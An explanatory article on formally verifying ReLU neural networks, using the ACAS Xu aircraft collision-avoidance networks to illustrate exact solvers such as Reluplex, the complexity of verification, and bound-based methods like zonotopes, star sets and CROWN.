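# Verifying large neural networks for safety-critical use: abstraction, sampling and the strength of the guarantee

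## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and why is aircraft collision avoidance the usual test?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network obeys a given rule on every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tested. Interest in it comes mainly from safety-critical engineering, where neural networks are an alternative to conventional software for tasks such as steering a car or an aircraft, and a rare wrong output may kill people. Much of the research has used a single example, a family of small networks that compute whether an unmanned aircraft should turn when another aircraft comes near.

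### Networks, properties and counterexamples

These networks are feed-forward, meaning that numbers pass through a series of layers from input to output without loops. Each node in a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If V is the list of values in one layer, W the matrix of weights leading to the next and B the next layer's biases, then the next layer's values are ReLU(WV + B). The output layer normally omits the ReLU. Verification starts after training has set the weights and biases, so the network being verified is a fixed, though very complicated, mathematical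 function.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the collision avoidance benchmark, illustrates the idea with a network of one input, two hidden nodes and one output. Suppose the hidden nodes compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), the output is the first minus the second, and the rule to verify is "for every x between −1 and 1, the output is at most 1". Running the network at −1, 0 and 0.5 gives acceptable outputs but doesn't check other inputs, such as 0.7. A proof by cases covers every x in the range. If x is at least 0, the second node is zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node is zero and the output is again x, which is below 0.

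A property is a rule of the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this condition". A counterexample is an input in the region for which the network's output breaks the condition. Verifiers usually search for one. They combine the network's equations with the limits on the input and the negation of the desired condition, then check whether any set of values satisfies all of these at once. If none does, the property holds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same convention in the field's annual contest, where each specification defines what counts as a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but there is no such quick test for a claim that none exists. When two tools disagree, the organisers therefore put the burden of proof on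 the one that reports a violation.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Completeness doesn't guarantee an answer in practice either, because a complete verifier that runs for a week without finishing tells its user no more than an incomplete one that answers "unknown". The competition's scoring treats a wrong answer as worse than no answer. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

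### What testing leaves open

Engineers had already tested collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that such testing cannot show the absence of faulty behaviour in a network, because a network is a continuous function. Spreading 1.5 million test points evenly over five inputs would give each input only about 17 different values. On a distance scale that runs to 60,760 feet, neighbouring tests would be more than 3,500 feet apart. A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but five 32-bit numbers allow up to 2^160 combinations, which is far too many to test. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that, for aviation certification, no finite test set can certify a network over a complete, potentially large input space.

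There is an exception when engineers round the inputs to a coarse grid before the network receives them, and then run the network on every grid point. This exhaustive run amounts to a proof, but only about the system with the rounding in place. Bak and Tran (2022) build on this idea in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

Many published results concern a weaker kind of property, local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if it gives the same answer at x and at every input x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, meaning that no coordinate of x′ differs from that of x by more than δ. The definition is popular partly because image recognition needs a property that can be stated without writing inequalities on pixels to define, say, a handwritten 7. It is enough to take one picture of a 7 and require that small changes not alter the answer.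 Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points on one of the aircraft networks. At one point they found a counterexample within a distance of 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. At three others the answer stayed the same up to 0.1, the largest distance they tried.

Robustness results at individual points are hard to combine into a statement about the whole system. A network that gives the same answer everywhere is robust at every point but useless to a pilot. A good network must also fail the test at some points. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues note that robustness should not hold near a decision boundary, where the correct answer changes, for example from "left" to "right". They also had more than 810,000 training points per network, too many to check one by one in practice, so they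 grouped neighbouring points with the same answer into boxes and checked the boxes. Verifying a property over a wide operating region avoids having to combine separate results, but someone must first be able to state the right answer throughout the region. Collision avoidance is one of the few applications in which people can do so.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry TCAS, a system that warns of an impending mid-air collision and tells the pilot how to avoid it. ACAS X is a family of systems intended to replace it, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled an encounter between the protected aircraft (the ownship) and another (the intruder) as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to further states with given probabilities and costs. They solved the model in advance to produce a table with a score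 for each possible advisory, or instruction, in each state of the encounter.

The table was too large for older certified avionics, which could hold perhaps 120 MB, and certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the raw table for horizontal manoeuvres at hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing it by a factor of 180 left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which still take more than 2 GB. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. A neural network that approximated the scores needed 2.4 MB. In simulation it did better than the table on most measures of safety and operation, which the researchers attribute to its smoothing out artefacts of the table's grid.

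The benchmark uses 45 such networks. Seven variables describe an encounter, and two of them determine which network the system runs: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which takes nine values from 0 to 100 seconds, and the previous advisory, which takes five values. The other five variables are the inputs to each network.

| Input | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ownship to intruder | ρ | 0 to 60,760 ft |
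| Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | θ | −π to π |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | ψ | −π to π |
| Speed of the ownship | v_own | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Speed of the intruder | v_int | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 nodes, for a total of 300 ReLUs, and about 13,300 weights and biases. All 45 networks together fit in less than 3 MB. The five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen use the opposite sign, so in their paper the system issues the advisory with the highest score.

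### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, numbered φ1 to φ10 in the literature. Some apply to nearly all 45 networks and others to just one.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict at most 1,500 | 45 |
| φ2 | As φ1, previous advisory a turn | Clear of conflict does not have the worst score | 36 |
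| φ3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Not clear of conflict | 42 |
| φ4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | Not clear of conflict | 42 |
| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 |
| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | 1 |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 |
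| φ9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 |
| φ10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | Clear of conflict | 1 |

φ3 requires that if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest of the five. An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a relative heading of 3.10 is almost exactly opposite, so the two aircraft are flying nearly head-on. They approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more and will meet in under a second, so a turn of 3 degrees per second can hardly help. φ3 is a reasonable requirement for the network's consistency, but proving it does not prove that the aircraft miss each other, which depends on how they move over time.

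φ7 covers a far wider region, the entire input range of the network for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and 100 seconds until the loss of vertical separation. The inputs satisfy 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ π, −π ≤ ψ ≤ π, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200. Throughout this region, neither strong left nor strong right may have the lowest score. φ7 is the only one of the ten properties on which Katz and colleagues' solver reached no answer at all before timing out.

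The ten properties are not requirements for a safe aircraft. When the solver found that φ2 was false on 35 of the 36 networks, its developers judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the properties against lookup tables instead of networks, with one table for each previous advisory, and found that φ1, φ2, φ5 and φ7 each fail on at least one table. Two facts weaken this result somewhat. Both φ5 and φ7 hold on the table for a previous advisory of clear of conflict, the only case for which Katz and colleagues stated them, and φ1 and φ2 concern scores, which Boniol and colleagues' encoding does not store. The result still shows that a rule can seem sensible and hold on a few networks without describing the logic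 that those networks are supposed to imitate.

### A prototype that became a benchmark

The 45 networks are an early research prototype, and the standardised ACAS Xu does not use them. The European standard, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), refers to lookup tables. It covers a module for climb and descend advisories as well as the horizontal module that the networks approximate. RTCA published the American counterpart in the same month. According to Boniol and colleagues, the operational system uses certified tables. They compared five of the prototype networks with those tables and found agreement on 92 to 99% of the states in which no turn is needed, but on only 57 to 70% of the states in which one is. Some of the disagreement may arise because the tables have changed. The five current tables hold nearly 90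 million states each, while the table that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen compressed held 120 million in total. With their preferred training method, a network preserved 90 to 94% of the turning advisories in the table it was trained on.

The networks nonetheless remained in use after their original purpose had passed, and were still among the benchmarks at the 2025 competition. In 2017 they were an order of magnitude larger than any network that verifiers had handled, but still small enough that verifying them seemed feasible. Their inputs are also physical quantities, so a person can write meaningful rules about them. Results on these networks are evidence about verification methods, and only indirectly about any aircraft now flying.

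### Three kinds of claim

Researchers use "verified" and similar words for claims of quite different strength. A sound verifier that proves φ3 establishes that the network obeys it at every point of the region. A sampling method may instead conclude, with a stated confidence, that the network obeys φ3 on at least a stated share of inputs. The network may still fail on some inputs, and the share refers to the distribution the samples came from, which may not resemble the encounters an aircraft will meet. NNV, one of the tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe, offers both kinds of guarantee. It uses exact and over-approximate analysis where it can, and for larger networks it uses a method based on conformal prediction that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Conformal prediction uses errors measured on sample data to construct a set that contains the next value with a chosen probability.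 The weakest claim is that testing has not refuted the property. A million simulated encounters without a violation support that claim, but testers cannot use them to quantify the remaining risk unless they chose the encounters by a known random procedure.

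## How does an exact solver prove a property, and why does it slow down as networks grow?

An exact solver is a sound and complete verifier that works on the network itself rather than a simplified version. This is possible because a ReLU network consists of linear pieces, but the solver is slow because there can be a huge number of them.

### From one network to many linear programs

A ReLU takes a sum b as input and outputs f = max(0, b). It is active when b is positive and inactive when b is negative. If a solver fixes the ReLU as active, it can replace this equation with f = b and b ≥ 0, and if it fixes the ReLU as inactive, it can use f = 0 and b ≤ 0. These conditions are linear, meaning that they only add up variables multiplied by constants.

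Once the solver has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, the network is a list of linear equations and inequalities. The limits on the input are also linear, and so is the negation of the required output condition, though it sometimes has to be split into a few cases. Finding values that satisfy all of these constraints, or showing that none exist, is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But each linear program covers only the inputs that produce one pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, and n undecided ReLUs have up to 2^n patterns. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has 300 ReLUs, that is up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

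Many patterns can never occur. In the two-node network of the previous section, whose hidden nodes compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), no input makes both sums positive. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that takes this into account. A network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of up to n nodes each has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. For an ACAS Xu network this comes to 50^30, or about 10^51, far below 2^300 but still far too many to list. A practical solver therefore has to rule out large groups of patterns at once.

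### How Reluplex postpones the split

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for the ACAS Xu networks, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts with a value for every variable, and some of these values may lie outside their permitted bounds. It then repeatedly picks a variable that is out of bounds and moves it back, adjusting others to keep the equations true. At any moment, each equation determines one variable from the rest. To change that variable directly, simplex must first rearrange the equation so that it determines a different one, a step called a pivot. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can move in the direction needed, the problem has no solution.

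Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input b and its output f. The equations that link the node to the preceding layer contain b, and those that link it to the next layer contain f. Simplex cannot enforce f = max(0, b) because the relation is not linear, so Reluplex allows it to be violated temporarily, much as simplex allows variables to go out of bounds. Reluplex repairs a violated pair by changing b to fit f, or f to fit b. If the repair pushes another variable out of bounds, simplex steps then correct it.

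Katz and colleagues use the two-node network as an example. Let x be the input, (b1, f1) and (b2, f2) the hidden nodes, and y the output. The equations are b1 = x, b2 = −x and y = f1 − f2. The solver must find an input between 0 and 1 for which the output is between 0.5 and 1. Such an input exists because this network's output always equals its input. The solver starts with all variables at zero.

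| Step | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not f1 − f2 |
| Raise f1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f1 is not max(0, b1) |
| Raise b1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b1 is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b2 is not −x |
| Lower b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

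(An auxiliary variable with both bounds set to zero holds the error in each equation, so the solver treats a false equation as one more variable out of bounds.) The third step breaks the first ReLU and the fourth repairs it. The solver finds the input 0.5 without fixing either ReLU as active or inactive.

Repairs alone may cycle without reaching an answer. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits on that ReLU when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. A split produces two subproblems, one with b ≥ 0 and one with b ≤ 0, and either may need further splits. A solution that respects every ReLU, in any branch, is a counterexample. To prove the property, the solver must show that no branch has such a solution.

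Bounds on the variables reduce the number of splits. If y = f1 − f2, f1 is at most 1 and f2 is at least 0, then y is at most 1. On the two-node network, this proves the rule from the previous section, that inputs between −1 and 1 never give an output above 1, without any splits. If the lower bound on b is positive throughout the region, the ReLU is active and the solver can skip the other case. Each split also tightens bounds elsewhere in the network. Katz and colleagues often observed that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

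Conflict analysis, a technique from solvers for logical formulas, saves further work. The solver may find a contradiction only after eight nested splits, even though the first five already imply it. It can then undo the last three splits together, without exploring the alternatives to each.

### What Reluplex proved about the ACAS Xu networks

Earlier tools built for neural networks had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. To see whether general-purpose solvers could do better, Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, allowing four hours per query. Four were SMT solvers, which check whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied, and the fifth was Gurobi, a commercial optimiser.

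| Solver | Queries solved, out of 8 | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 s |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 s |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 s |

Judging by its logs, Gurobi was quick whenever it could avoid case splitting and ran out of time whenever it could not. The comparison has two weaknesses. Every query had a solution, so it measures how fast the solvers find an example, not how fast they prove that none exists. The SMT solvers also used exact arithmetic, while Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which is faster but introduces rounding error.

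The main experiment, on the ten properties, did include proofs. In the results below, time and splits are totals over the networks in each row, and depth is each network's greatest number of nested splits, averaged over the row.

| Property | Outcome | Time (s) | Splits | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Proved on 41 networks | 394,517 | 1,522,384 | 47 |
| φ1 | Timed out on 4 | – | – | – |
| φ2 | Proved on 1 | 463 | 88,388 | 55 |
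| φ2 | Violated on 35 | 82,419 | 284,515 | 44 |
| φ3 | Proved on 42 | 28,156 | 52,080 | 22 |
| φ4 | Proved on 42 | 12,475 | 23,940 | 21 |
| φ5 | Proved on 1 | 19,355 | 58,914 | 46 |
| φ6 | Proved on 1 | 180,288 | 548,496 | 50 |
| φ7 | Timed out on 1 | – | – | – |
| φ8 | Violated on 1 | 40,102 | 116,697 | 69 |
| φ9 | Proved on 1 | 99,634 | 227,002 | 48 |
| φ10 | Proved on 1 | 19,944 | 88,520 | 49 |

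Proving φ1 took about 2.7 hours per network on average, while proving φ6 took 50 hours on a single network. The search depth stayed below 70 in a network of 300 ReLUs, far from the worst case. Two properties, φ2 and φ8, were violated. The developers accepted the behaviour that violated φ2. The counterexample to φ8 was an input on which the network contradicted the lookup table, which confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already revealed and that the developers intended to remove by retraining.

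All 45 networks have the same architecture, and therefore the same number of ReLUs, yet one proof takes minutes and another takes days. Much of the difference comes from the size of the input region. The proofs of φ3 and φ4, which cover narrow regions, averaged 11 and 5 minutes per network, while the proof of φ7, which covers an entire input range, timed out. Robustness tests around a single point show the effect more clearly, because only the allowed distance changes. At one of the five points that Katz and colleagues tested, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. In a small region most ReLUs stay in one state, so the solver has few left to decide, and that number grows as the region widens.

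A larger network has more undecided ReLUs even if the region stays the same. Katz and colleagues had this problem when they tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, which requires two copies of the network. Doubling the ReLUs from 300 to 600 squares the number of possible patterns, and they succeeded only on small networks. Later solvers still search through cases, but with better bounds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the winner of the 2025 competition combined branch and bound with bounds computed on graphics processors, while the runner-up, NeuralSAT, kept the design of an SMT solver.

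### Why the problem is hard for every solver

Better engineering can cut the number of cases on many networks, but probably no solver is fast on all of them, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most researchers doubt that P equals NP, but nobody has proved it either way.

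The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which contains three true-or-false variables or their negations. The problem is to find values that make at least one entry in every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, illustrate the translation with the formula

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3).

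Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with entries p, q and r becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r), which is 1 if at least one entry is 1 and 0 if none is. The output node adds the clause values, so the network outputs 3 exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. For example, the input (0, 1, 1, 0) gives 3, while (0, 1, 0, 0) fails the last clause and gives 2. A verifier that can decide whether any assignment makes the output 3 can therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

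However, a network's inputs are real numbers, and the translation fails when they are fractions. If every input is 0.5, the entries of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause counts as true, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues anticipated this and added nodes meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange found that these nodes do not work. The nodes compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small number ε, and the result must lie between 0 and ε. At x = 0.5 the result is 0, so 0.5 is allowed. An extended version of the Reluplex paper fixed this, and Sälzer and Lange give a simpler fix, max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

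Sälzer and Lange also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, which must show that the problem is in NP. The original argument was that anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a counterexample might need an enormous number of digits to write down. They instead use the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs as the proposed solution. Checking the pattern means solving one linear program, and a standard theorem about linear programs guarantees a counterexample of manageable length if one exists. It follows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

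Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is one of three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Verification is harder still when a network runs repeatedly on its own output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that, with no limit on the number of runs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether repeated runs of a network at most four nodes wide can lead from a given starting region to a given target region.

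NP-completeness describes only the worst case, so a network trained to avoid collisions may be easier to verify than one built to encode a difficult formula. The shallow searches of Reluplex suggest that the trained networks are much easier. NP-completeness also does not determine how fast the worst-case running time grows, since an algorithm can be slower than polynomial and still far faster than 2^n.

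### What the 2026 refutation changed

For estimates of that growth, researchers relied on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0. Applied to the translation above, it would have shown that exponential growth in the number of ReLUs is unavoidable. In the version with one hidden layer, a formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with 2n + m ReLUs. A verifier with subexponential running time in the number of ReLUs would then have solved 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allowed. (This step also uses a standard result that the hard formulas need only have a number of clauses proportional to n.)

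Froese and colleagues used the hypothesis to derive a different bound, in terms of the number of inputs d. They encoded the problem of finding a clique, a set of k nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another, in a small network with k inputs. If the hypothesis holds, the exponent in any clique algorithm's running time must grow at least in proportion to k. They concluded that listing all the linear regions, which takes roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, is "essentially optimal" for verification.

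The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, and Anthropic followed with its own, the work of an internal Claude model, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies also produced versions for the proof checker Lean. A month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported that a simpler refutation had appeared. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), times a polynomial in the formula's size. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

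Both lower bounds on verification have therefore lost their support. As Fortnow points out, the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false, and nobody has derived a faster verifier from it. NP-completeness never depended on the hypothesis. Froese and colleagues also have results that rest on a weaker assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which has not been refuted. It implies that verification time cannot be bounded by a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a function of the number of inputs, d. Unlike the stronger hypothesis, it does not rule out an exponent that grows like the square root of d.

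Theorists have begun to prove lower bounds from other assumptions. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers some of the lost bounds and proves seven for graph problems and set systems. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes using a 1990 conjecture about satisfiability that is still plausible despite the new algorithms.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not give a faster verifier. The translation described so far turns formulas into networks, but a verifier that used the new algorithm would have to turn networks into formulas. Such a translation exists, since verification is in NP, but it can greatly increase the number of variables. Fortnow makes the same point about two other NP-complete problems, Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman, which the new algorithm does not speed up.

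By a rough count, describing one ACAS Xu network directly in true-or-false terms would take more than ten million variables, because the network performs about 13,000 multiplications and each 32-bit multiplication takes on the order of a thousand variables. At that size log log n / √log n is still about 0.94 (with logarithms to base 2), so even if the unstated constant in the running time were 1, the bound would be around 2 to the power of nine million. By comparison, trying every pattern of the 300 ReLUs takes at most 2^300 linear programs.

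## How do bounds on neuron values make larger networks provable?

An exact solver works through cases until it has determined whether each relevant ReLU is active or inactive. Another method uses less computation by bounding each neuron's output over the whole input region and working through cases only when those bounds are too loose to prove the property. The verifier starts with a set that contains every allowed input. At each layer, it computes a set that contains every value the layer can produce. If the output set contains only acceptable values, the property holds.

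To keep the computation fast, the verifier uses simply shaped sets, which usually contain some values that the network cannot produce. Such a set is an over-approximation, and using it in place of the real values is a form of abstraction. Merging neurons into a smaller network is another form. If the output set includes unacceptable values, the network may produce them, or they may be there only because of the over-approximation. The verifier must then return "unknown" or try again with a more exact set, which is called refinement. A loose set can therefore prevent a proof, but it won't lead to a false one, leaving aside rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic.

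A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to compare the methods:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

We want to prove that y ≤ 0.6. This is true because y is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there. As before, b is the input of a ReLU and f is its output, so b1 = x, b2 = x − 0.5 and y = f1 − f2.

### Intervals

The simplest shape is an interval, with a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the upper bound for each term with a positive weight and the lower bound for each term with a negative weight. A ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which is exact for that neuron considered on its own. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

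In the example, f1 lies between 0 and 1 and f2 between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which does not prove the claim. Reaching 1 would require f1 = 1 and f2 = 0 at the same time, but f1 is 1 only at x = 1, where f2 is 0.5. Intervals don't capture how neurons that depend on the same input are related, and the resulting error grows from layer to layer.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope preserves part of that connection. It describes each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, unknowns that each range from −1 to 1. Neurons can share a symbol, so a common influence cancels when the network subtracts one neuron's value from another's. Zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly, and only the ReLUs introduce error.

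Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, give the ReLU rule used in their verifier DeepZ. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear and the rule is exact. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is undecided, and the verifier encloses its graph between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l). The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. Of all valid pairs of parallel lines, these enclose the smallest area. The new value is

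f = λb + μ + με, with μ = −ul / (2(u − l)),

where ε is a new noise symbol that covers the gap between the lines.

For the first ReLU, l = −1 and u = 1, so f1 = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε1. For the second, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so f2 = 0.25x + 0.0625 + 0.1875ε2. Subtracting gives

y = 0.25x + 0.1875 + 0.25ε1 − 0.1875ε2,

which is at most 0.875. Half of the x in f1 has cancelled, so the bound is better than the interval bound. It is still too high because ε1 and ε2 vary independently, while the real errors of the two ReLUs both depend on x.

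The time to process a ReLU is proportional to the number of noise symbols, and every undecided ReLU adds one. A wider input region leaves more ReLUs undecided, which makes the analysis slower and less exact. Singh and colleagues measured this on a network of 34,688 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, DeepZ proved local robustness for 97% of test images when each pixel could change by 0.1, for 79% at 0.2 and for 37% at 0.3, while the average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds. On a network of 88,500 hidden units, it proved robustness for 97% of images at 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. These networks are over a hundred times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but their developers had trained them with DiffAI, a method that uses similar bounds during training.

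### Star sets

A star set also consists of a centre and weighted directions, but linear inequalities can restrict the weights jointly, so it can describe a zonotope from which a plane has cut off a piece. The exact way to handle an undecided ReLU is to cut the star in two at b = 0 and set f = b on the positive side and f = 0 on the negative side. In the example this leaves three non-empty stars, with x below 0, between 0 and 0.5, and above 0.5. Their largest outputs are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which proves the claim. But the number of stars can double at every undecided ReLU, like the number of cases in an exact solver.

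The approximate way keeps one star and adds f as a new variable with three inequalities:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b and f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

These constraints enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The verifier then solves a linear program to find the largest output, and may solve two more for each neuron to find l and u. In the example, the first ReLU satisfies f1 ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, and the linear program finds a maximum of y = 0.75 at x = 0.5, where f1 = 0.75 and f2 = 0. The real network outputs 0.5 at that input, so the result is a spurious counterexample, a violation that exists only in the abstraction.

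Two tools in the 2025 competition, nnenum and NNV, use star sets. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, NNV first runs a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and then, where possible, the exact method. When a property is false, the exact method can construct the full set of inputs that violate it.

### Linear bounds: CROWN and DeepPoly

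Linear programs are slow for large networks and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). Two similar methods avoid them by keeping only one upper and one lower line for each neuron. These are CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. For an undecided ReLU with bounds l < 0 < u, the lines are

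λb ≤ max(0, b) ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. A short proof shows that both lines are valid:

- If b is negative, the ReLU gives 0. The lower line is then at most 0, and the upper line is at least 0 because b ≥ l.
- If b is at least 0, the ReLU gives b. The lower line is at most b because λ ≤ 1, and the upper line is at least b because b ≤ u.

The proof requires l and u to be true bounds. Bounds estimated from samples would support only a statistical claim.

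The triangle has two lower edges, f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b, and these methods replace them with a single line to limit computation. If they kept both edges, a later neuron that depends on p such neurons with positive weights would have 2^p combinations of lower edges, and the number would grow further with each layer.

To bound the output from above, the verifier writes it in terms of the last hidden layer, then replaces each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if it is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain, a procedure called back-substitution. The result is a linear function of the inputs, which the verifier can maximize over a box in one step by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower limit if it is negative.

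In the example, back-substitution gives

y ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − λ(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − λ)x + 0.5 + 0.5λ.

| λ for the second ReLU | Bound as a function of x | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5x + 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25x + 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.5x + 1 | 1.5 |

The best slope depends on the rest of the network. Here it is 0.5, which gives the same bound as the linear program. A slope of 0.25, which the zonotope uses, gives the zonotope's result. DeepPoly chooses whichever of 0 and 1 makes the lines enclose the smaller area, and selects 0 when u ≤ −l, as in this example. Its lines enclose an area of 0.5 around the second ReLU, compared with 0.75 for the zonotope, but its final bound of 1 is looser. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) also reports that tighter lines at individual neurons sometimes lead to looser bounds on the output.

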